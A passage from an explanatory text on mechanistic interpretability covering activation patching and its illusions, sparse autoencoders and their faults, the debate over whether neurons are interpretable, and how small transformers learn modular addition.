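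Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score is not evidence that sparse autoencoders learn anything extra from a trained model. They leave open the possibility that the autoencoders do. An earlier study had found that such scores did distinguish trained from random networks with a single layer. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap between trained and random networks in small models than in large ones, which are the models people most want to explain.

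### Changing a model from the inside

Researchers can use a saliency map or a probe only to observe a model. To test whether an internal value matters, they can perform an *intervention*, which means changing that value and checking whether the output changes.

*Ablation* removes a part by replacing its activation with a fixed value. In the loan network, the unit that responds to card use has the value 20 for the applicant. If an engineer sets it to 0, the applicant's score rises from 45 to 85. Some researchers use the unit's average value over many inputs instead of zero. If that average were 10, the score would rise only to 65. The unit's measured effect is therefore 40 points or 20, depending on the replacement value.

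*Steering* adds an amount to an activation, usually along a chosen direction. Adding 5 to the card unit lowers every applicant's score by 10, including applicants who use less than 30 per cent of their limit, for whom the unit normally does nothing. Steering shows that a part can affect the output, but not that the model was using it.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with the one the model computes for a different input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two landmarks:

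1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", where the model predicts "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again with the stored activation in place of the component's own, and let the rest of the model compute as usual.

If the model now predicts "Paris", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. Often the change is only partial, so researchers measure how much of the difference the patch recovers. Suppose the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome" is 4 on the first prompt, −4 on the second and 2 after patching. These figures are invented, but the calculation is standard:

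$$\text{recovery} = \frac{2 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = \frac{6}{8} = 75\%$$

Barez and colleagues warn that this figure can go above 100 per cent or below zero, and that it becomes unreliable when the two prompts already give similar outputs. The choice of prompts also limits the conclusion, because a component that carries only the landmark's name, which later layers use to look up the city, could do as well in this experiment as one that carries the city itself.

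A part is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour breaks down when researchers ablate the part. It is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything else. A part can be one without being the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two units both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting one unit to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input, so each unit is sufficient but neither is necessary.

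In the small exclusive-or network, by contrast, the second hidden unit is necessary but not sufficient. Without it, the inputs 1 and 1 give 2 instead of 0, but on its own it gives the wrong output for every pair except 0 and 0. The first hidden unit on its own gets three of the four cases right, so a researcher could report that it explains 75 per cent of the behaviour. Yet the missing case is the only one that separates "exactly one input is 1" from "at least one input is 1". The same problem could arise in language models, where, according to Barez and colleagues, a *circuit* (a set of parts and connections that together carry out a computation) typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

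### When an intervention misleads

Ablation can miss a component that the model uses. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when researchers ablate one component of a large language model, others that are normally inactive can take over, which some people call the hydra effect. The output then stays the same, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the ablated component was doing nothing.

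Makelov and colleagues showed how patching can produce the opposite error. As a simple example, suppose a component's activation is two numbers, $(a, b)$. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but no later part of the model uses it. The second would push the output towards "Paris" if it were positive, but it is 0 for both prompts. The component therefore contributes nothing to either answer, and patching all of it changes $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ without affecting the output.

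Researchers often want to find the exact direction in which a component stores some information, and so they patch only along that direction. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$\text{patched} = \text{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

where $\text{act}_B$ is the component's activation on the second prompt, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure how far the two activations extend along $v$. Take $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Then $p_A$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $p_B$ is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, and the patched activation is

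$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, a value it did not have for either prompt, and the output moves towards "Paris". The patch caused this through a route that the model was not using, so a researcher who saw only this result would wrongly think they had found where the model stores the city.

Makelov and colleagues found this in a real language model whose task was to complete a sentence with the right person's name. An algorithm searched one MLP layer for the direction with the greatest effect and found one that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had shown that the layer contributed almost nothing. They argue that such directions probably exist in every MLP layer between two components that pass information to each other. The problem doesn't affect every result of this kind. In the same task, they found another direction that did carry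 the information, and confirmed this with further experiments on how the model used it.

Wu and colleagues defended the method in 2024, arguing that directions found this way are still useful because they let people predict and control the model (summarised by Méloux and colleagues). That is true for someone who only wants to change the output, but the directions would mislead someone who wants to know how the model normally gets to "Paris".

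### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even without illusions of this kind, the evidence may fit more than one explanation, as with the 85 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in one exclusive-or network. They also started with two different algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for places where the network might be carrying them out. A match passed only if changing a step in the algorithm affected the output in the same way as changing the corresponding units in the network. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements.

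As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

Better experiments can rule out some rival explanations. In the network where A and B both copy the input, three circuits reproduce the output: A alone, B alone, and both together. We can't use simplicity to choose between A alone and B alone, because they are interchangeable. But suppose a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. The same experiment on B rules out A alone, which leaves the circuit with both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out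 that this works because we know in advance which experiment to run. The main difficulty in a large network is finding that experiment.

If understanding requires finding the one true explanation, a researcher whose evidence fits 85 circuits does not understand the network better by picking one. They should report all 85 and keep experimenting until one is left, which may never happen. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and few people would conclude from this that physicists don't understand how a pendulum moves.

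If understanding requires only a useful explanation, several explanations of the same network can qualify. Williams and colleagues take this view. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. An explanation can meet this standard for one purpose and fail it for another. In the A-and-B network, the circuit with A alone is adequate for predicting ordinary outputs, but someone who relies on it to stop the network from ever outputting 1 will disable A and fail.

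The second view fits the four abilities better, but rival explanations still matter. A person can predict a model's output from any explanation that gives the right answers. To say what would change the output, they have to rule out rivals that imply different effects for the same change. To name the mechanism, they have to rule out rivals in which different parts of the model produce the output. If two explanations match on all of these points, a person can accept both.

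### Why a score needs a baseline

A *baseline* is a simpler method that an interpretability tool must beat to be worth using. For example, if a tool is meant to detect angry customers from a model's activations, the obvious baseline is to read the customers' messages.

A score is hard to judge without a baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some sparse autoencoders on a trained language model in the usual way, and others with some of the main components kept at or near random values. If the standard tests measured what the autoencoders had learned, the fully trained ones should have scored much higher.

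| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In one of the partly random versions, directions could still move up to about 37 degrees from where they started, which is enough for a direction to line up quite well with a feature it was initially unrelated to. So the table does not show that learning is pointless, though it does show that a score of 0.87 on feature descriptions is not much of an achievement.

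Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. When some features were common and others rare, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, while still accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones, so the autoencoders may miss the features that matter to someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

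### A framework for testing explanations

Missing baselines are one of several problems that Barez and colleagues see in how researchers test interpretability methods. Researchers also tend to report hand-picked examples, leave out failures, and use measures that can't be compared across methods. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues propose testing every method in five respects:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
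|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Share of inputs on which changing them has a clear effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement across random seeds or paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost after ablation |
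| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Correct predictions with the explanation, minus correct predictions without it |

Researchers would first state which behaviour they want to explain and what would count as success. They would then choose baselines, such as random directions or single neurons, run the method with several seeds and settings, and report all five results, including the bad ones. To test causal validity, they would also ablate random parts of the same size as those named in the explanation, because removing a large enough piece of almost any network damages its performance.

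The first four dimensions test the explanation, and only the fifth tests whether anyone has gained an ability from it, and so whether it has produced understanding in the sense used here. Researchers are also most likely to skip the fifth, because studies with people are slow and expensive. Barez and colleagues acknowledge the time and expense, and also that there is often no principled way to decide what score is high enough.

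The framework does not measure how many incompatible explanations would score equally well, although disagreement between seeds would reveal some of them. Its suggested baselines also omit a network with random weights, the control that revealed the problem with the saliency maps.

### Checks for any interpretability claim

- **A possible failure.** Look for a result that would have proved the claim wrong. If there is none, the explanation has not passed a test.
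- **A random network.** Find out what the method gives when the weights or the training labels are random.
- **A simpler method.** Compare the score with that of a cheap alternative, such as reading the prompt.
- **The verb.** "The activations contain this information" needs only a probe. "The model uses it" needs an intervention.
- **The replacement value.** If researchers ablated or patched something, check what they put in its place, and whether changing random parts of the same size had a similar effect.
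- **The whole component.** If patching one direction changes the output but patching the entire component does not, suspect an illusion.
- **Rival explanations.** Ask whether anyone looked for another explanation that passes the same tests, and which experiment would separate the two.
- **New inputs.** Check whether the explanation works on cases that played no part in finding it, and on which cases it fails.

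## Do a model's parts have meanings that people can name?

An explanation of a network has to refer to its parts, and the obvious parts are the neurons. In the loan network, one hidden neuron responds only to card use above 30 per cent, so an engineer can name it and use the name in an explanation. For several years most researchers thought that few neurons in large networks were like this, but that view was challenged in 2026.

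### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues later studied it neuron by neuron. To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher collects the images that give it the highest values and looks for what they have in common. Sometimes the common feature is obvious, such as a dog's head in every image. But one neuron in InceptionV1 had high values for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

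A neuron that seems to respond to several unrelated things is *polysemantic*. The only accurate name for one such neuron was "cat face or car front", so someone who saw a high value could not tell which was in the picture.

Neurons in language models looked less interpretable. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

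### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Suppose a model has only two numbers in which to record whether a text is about dogs, cars or music. It can give each feature a direction, with the three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

$$\text{dogs} = (1,\ 0), \qquad \text{cars} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \text{music} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

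The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, entry by entry, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

| The text is about | Activation | Dogs | Cars | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cars | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Music | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
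| Dogs and cars | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly. Two that occur together are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. So the scheme works as long as features rarely occur together, which is plausible for language, since most topics are absent from most texts. It also works better in larger spaces, because a few thousand dimensions have room for far more than a few thousand nearly perpendicular directions, which barely interfere with one another.

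We can treat the two numbers as neurons. The first is −0.5 for both cars and music, so a person who looks only at that neuron can't tell them apart. If superposition is the reason, they share a value because of how the directions fit into the space, and there is little point in asking what cars and music have in common.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. Suppose two neurons represent only two features, with dogs at (0.7, 0.7) and cars at (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are perpendicular, so the features don't overlap. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary in which Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, explains that superposition implies polysemantic neurons but that polysemantic neurons can have other causes.

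### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the features are directions spread across many neurons, researchers have to find those directions before they can name them. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of such directions.

It has two parts. The *encoder* takes an activation $x$ and computes a value for every feature in the dictionary. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, with ReLU as the function that removes negative values:

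$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The list $f$ is much longer than $x$, and most of its entries should be zero. The *decoder* then tries to rebuild the activation from those values:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following loss as small as possible over a very large number of activations:

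$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second is the sparsity term, which adds a penalty for every feature the autoencoder uses, weighted by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Researchers also keep each feature's direction at length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making its directions longer and its feature values smaller.

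The example with three features shows why the second term is needed. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every feature doesn't change the reconstruction. The values (1, 0, 0) reconstruct the "dogs" activation exactly, but so do (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (3, 2, 2). Their sparsity penalties are $\lambda$, $2.5\lambda$ and $7\lambda$, so the loss favors (1, 0, 0) over the other two, and only the "dogs" feature is active.

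The sparsity penalty also makes feature values slightly too small. Suppose the true value of the dog feature is 1. If the autoencoder gives it a value of $1 - \delta$, the squared error is $\delta^2$ but the penalty falls by $\lambda\delta$, so the total is lowest when $\delta = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the feature comes out as 0.95. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest features for each activation.

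### Putting names on features and scoring them

A trained autoencoder gives researchers numbered features without names. A second language model supplies the names by describing the passages in which a feature is active, as in the study by Heap and colleagues. Researchers commonly score the description in one of two ways. In *detection*, a judge model reads the description and some new passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. In *simulation*, the judge predicts the feature's value at every token, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values.

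A detection score depends heavily on the other passages in the test. Suppose a feature is active only where a text mentions Colorado, and the second model has described it as "American places". This description will score nearly as well as the right one if the other passages are random text. Researchers need to include passages about Utah and Texas to show that it is too broad.

The description can also be accurate about the passages and still miss what the part does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the output towards the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John".

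Early results with autoencoders were still impressive. The median feature scored 12 out of 14 on the scale where the median neuron scored 0. In May 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized commercial model, and extracted up to 34 million features. According to a forum summary in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, the features responded to the same concept in different languages, and in images as well as text. When the researchers held the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge.

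This intervention on a commercial model showed that at least some of the names had a causal meaning. But the dictionary had large gaps. Although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

### Faults in the dictionary

The rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is never quite the same as $x$, and the difference matters more than it appears to. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's residual stream at one layer with the autoencoder's version usually made the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had made the damage look small by reporting it as a change in loss, which measures how far off the predictions are. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing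 loss takes far more computing power when it is already low. Nanda replied that this seemed true, though converting a loss into an amount of computing power is hard to do properly. Explanations built from the features therefore leave out something that the model uses and that nobody has named.

Another fault is *feature splitting*. If researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one feature for mathematical text may become separate features for algebra, geometry and statistics. None of these is wrong, but the number of features a model "has" depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

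*Feature absorption* does more harm, and the sparsity term encourages it. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions, $s$ and $t$, each of length 1. The word "short" always starts with S, so its activation is $s + t$. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction incurs a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. But if its second feature points along $s + t$, which has length 1.41, that feature alone can reconstruct the activation without error, and the penalty falls to $1.41\lambda$.

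Training rewards the arrangement with fewer active features, so the feature for "starts with S" is inactive on "short", though it still works for other words. A person who examined the passages where the feature was active would see only words starting with S, name it "starts with S", and wrongly predict that it would be active on "short". David Chanin and colleagues first described this problem, using the first letters of words.

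The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the random numbers from which its training starts. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the same data from the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 per cent of their features. If the features were simply the model's own units, two runs ought to agree much more. This disagreement, and the high description scores that Heap and colleagues got from random networks, make it hard to treat a well-named feature as a discovery about the model without further tests.

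Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the features helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. In March 2025 the team reported that probes using autoencoder features did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations, especially on kinds of prompts not in the training data. The ordinary probe was the natural baseline, and it also needed less compute. Training new autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority. However, this was only one task, and a probe needs labelled examples of what it should find, which nobody has for an unknown fault.

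### Going back to neurons

By then, the case for autoencoders rested largely on the belief that neurons were useless for explaining models. Arora and colleagues tested one part of this belief, that explanations based on neurons would need too many of them.

Their task was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", a good model prefers "does" to "do", and after "The athletes that the managers like" it prefers "do". Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit in Llama 3.1 8B that produces this preference. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value, and measured how much of the preference remained:

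$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ is the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one, so the calculation works like the one for recovery in activation patching. They also ran the reverse test, averaging out the circuit and keeping the rest, which should remove almost all of the preference for the right verb. The first test checks whether the circuit is sufficient for that preference, and the second checks whether it is necessary.

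Two technical changes made the neurons look much better than in earlier work. One was that Arora and colleagues used the neuron values themselves, where previous comparisons had used the output of each MLP, after it has shrunk those values back to the width of the residual stream. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They think this is because the model applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons, while nothing encourages them to line up with single entries of the output.

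The other change was in how they chose neurons. They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its value between the singular and plural sentences by the gradient of the verb preference. They computed this gradient in a copy of the model that replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations, which makes the gradient less noisy. With both changes, about 200 of the model's nearly 460,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller.

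A circuit of only two hundred neurons can control a verb without any of them having a meaning that a person could name. But the result removes a reason to train a second network before examining the first. Analyzing the neurons directly also avoids reconstruction error, because the model itself computes with them.

### The claim that networks are "already clean"

Cammarata's essay goes much further. He helped find the original evidence for superposition, and now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. In his new account, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. This is a better kind of explanation than "cat face or car front" because it implies that other V-shaped objects should activate the neuron, which anyone with the network can check.

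The best-known example of superposition in InceptionV1 was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons in the next layer. The idea was that later neurons would recover the car feature from this combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neurons do this, and that he knows of no other published circuit with that structure.

He blames the unreadable last layer of InceptionV1 on its design and on weak tools. He rates 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer as easy to interpret when the network keeps the same size and training data but uses design improvements that later became standard. He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack more unrelated things into each neuron, but neurons in his small networks covered broader categories instead, such as one neuron for many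 kinds of car. This experiment is the most persuasive part of the essay because the two hypotheses predict different results, though he judged the neurons' readability himself.

For language models, he gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The estimates are for neuron "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron, because a neuron in this kind of model can take large values of either sign, and each sign may have its own meaning.

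| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Much depends on what counts as "related". Cammarata believes that most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". That history is believable, but someone told only that the neuron stands for "do it yourself" would not predict a response to "iy". People can also find a path of associations between almost any two things, so a proper control would measure how often judges find a link between randomly paired topics. Cammarata himself warns that his percentages depend on where he sets the threshold and how many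 of a neuron's weaker responses he counts.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the companion paper from Cammarata's employer Goodfire, replaced some of these judgements with measurements. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model has many small MLPs, called "experts", instead of one large one, and sends each token through only a few of them.

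They first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every run, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced which other parts of the model make each neuron activate and which parts use its output, and grouped its activations by role. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second role related to tornadoes.

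Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description, a judge model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but this was the easy version of the test, in which the comparison was with random text. The simulation result is more impressive. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions. When Tigges and colleagues substituted the values that a judge had predicted from the description, they repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage, though that figure covers only strong activations. They also claim less in the paper than in the essay's title, and accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

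Shone and Dunlap reached a similar view by studying neurons' outputs. Each neuron adds one fixed direction to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current value, so they asked what that addition represents in the rest of the model. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron seems to have two meanings when judged by what activates it, but only one when judged by what it adds.

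Some recent evidence favours principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, over neurons. In a user study on AlexNet, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that people understood explanations better when the explanations used these components. But AlexNet dates from 2012, and Cammarata claims that newer designs are more readable.

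A model can have readable neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is much greater. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, nearly 460,000 neurons write into a stream that is 4,096 numbers wide, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference. If she is right, researchers can read the MLPs neuron by neuron but will still need other tools for the residual stream.

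### How much the names cover

The essay drew strong objections. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

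Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent are compatible because they describe different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons for which a person can find a main theme, while Hilton's is a rough guess at how much of the computation anyone can explain, including how neurons combine and why their values are what they are. Neither is a precise measurement, and Hilton could be right even if people could name every neuron in a model. Cammarata has said that some people took his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

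A more specific worry concerns the texts behind the results. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and proposes harder ones:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- strings of random words
- rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts
- attempts to get round a model's safety training

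An average over ordinary text can hide large increases in loss on rare cases, which are often the ones that safety researchers care about. If average loss rises by 2.9 per cent, the model may have got slightly worse everywhere, or its loss may have nearly quadrupled on one token in 100 and stayed the same on the rest.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons a model had to keep for each token. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, the larger ones needed a smaller share. For Gemma 3, Google's open family, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number kept still rose.

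| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At five seconds per name, a person would take almost 400 hours to read the names of the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token. A particular behaviour may involve far fewer neurons, such as the 200 for verb agreement, but those 200 only account for a preference between two verb forms.

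The Goodfire model also looks less sparse when all its experts are counted. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Inneratom-ai calculated that, with that expert included, the model had kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, rather than 7.8. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12 per cent are enough. The study counts the neurons that matter but doesn't test whether their names are right, and inneratom-ai has not yet published a planned test of the 90 per cent claim.

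### What a person can do with the names

Naming a part of a model mostly helps people predict that part's activity. Knowing that a neuron will be active on a passage about Colorado is not enough to predict what the model will write next. The names can still be useful for sorting text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they are most useful where nobody has labelled examples yet.

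They help more with predicting what would change an output. Shone and Dunlap found that adding a neuron's direction to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. Making a model get a fact wrong by removing something was harder. They usually had to change many neurons, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. So someone who finds a neuron for the right concept can often use it to push the model towards that concept, but can't assume that the model will fail without that neuron.

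People know only some of the limits within which a name is accurate. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their effect when their values are in the top or bottom 3 per cent, and that their descriptions work best for the strongest activations, so a person can take that range into account when using them. People have no such range for an absorbed feature. Its name fits every passage in which it is active, but the feature can stay inactive on a word that the name covers, and nobody will notice unless they check that word.

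Knowing what each part of a model represents is not enough to understand how the parts work together. In the loan network, someone could correctly label one unit "card use above 30 per cent" and another "new accounts" and still not know that the first subtracts two points for each percentage point, or that the two deductions are added together. That information is in the connections between the units, and a language model has billions of these connections.

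## Can the steps that led to an answer be recovered?

In a few very small networks, researchers have traced how the connections turn an input into an answer in enough detail to write the method down as a formula. In commercial language models, they have recovered only some of the steps that led to particular answers.

### Adding numbers on a clock

*Modular addition* starts again from zero at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, so 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and more than 200,000 weights to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all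 the others right too.

They found that the network turns each number into an angle. It represents a number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. The attention and MLP layers then combine the values for the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

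Finally, the network gives every possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 becomes 300 degrees and 5 becomes 150 degrees. Their cosines are 0.5 and −0.87, and their sines are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give

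$$\cos = 0.5 \times (-0.87) - (-0.87) \times 0.5 = 0$$

$$\sin = (-0.87) \times (-0.87) + 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 1$$

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, which is three o'clock. But the wrong answers 2 and 4 score 0.87, not far below the right answer's 1, and with 113 numbers the gap would be less than 0.002. The network gets round this by using five frequencies and adding up the scores. On the clock, a second frequency is already a great help:

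| Candidate answer | Score with $k=1$ | Score with $k=5$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The weights and activations fit this account. The weights from the neurons to the output match sines and cosines at the five frequencies with an error of less than 0.55 per cent, and 433 of the 512 neurons mostly follow a single frequency. The interventions are stronger evidence. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, the network did much worse. When they removed everything except those five, its loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise.

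Knowing the algorithm also let them track progress during training that the network's outputs did not show. They measured how much the network depended on the five frequencies at each stage. Most of the algorithm formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on new sums hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

### The same task with another algorithm

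In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. An ordinary one-layer transformer learned the method above, which they call the Clock. The Clock requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention makes easy. When they fixed the attention weights so that the weights didn't depend on the input, the network learned a different method, the Pizza.

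A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs:

$$\text{midpoint} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. For example, on a 12-hour clock, 1 + 2 and 10 + 5 both make 3, and their midpoints lie on the same line, on opposite sides of the centre.

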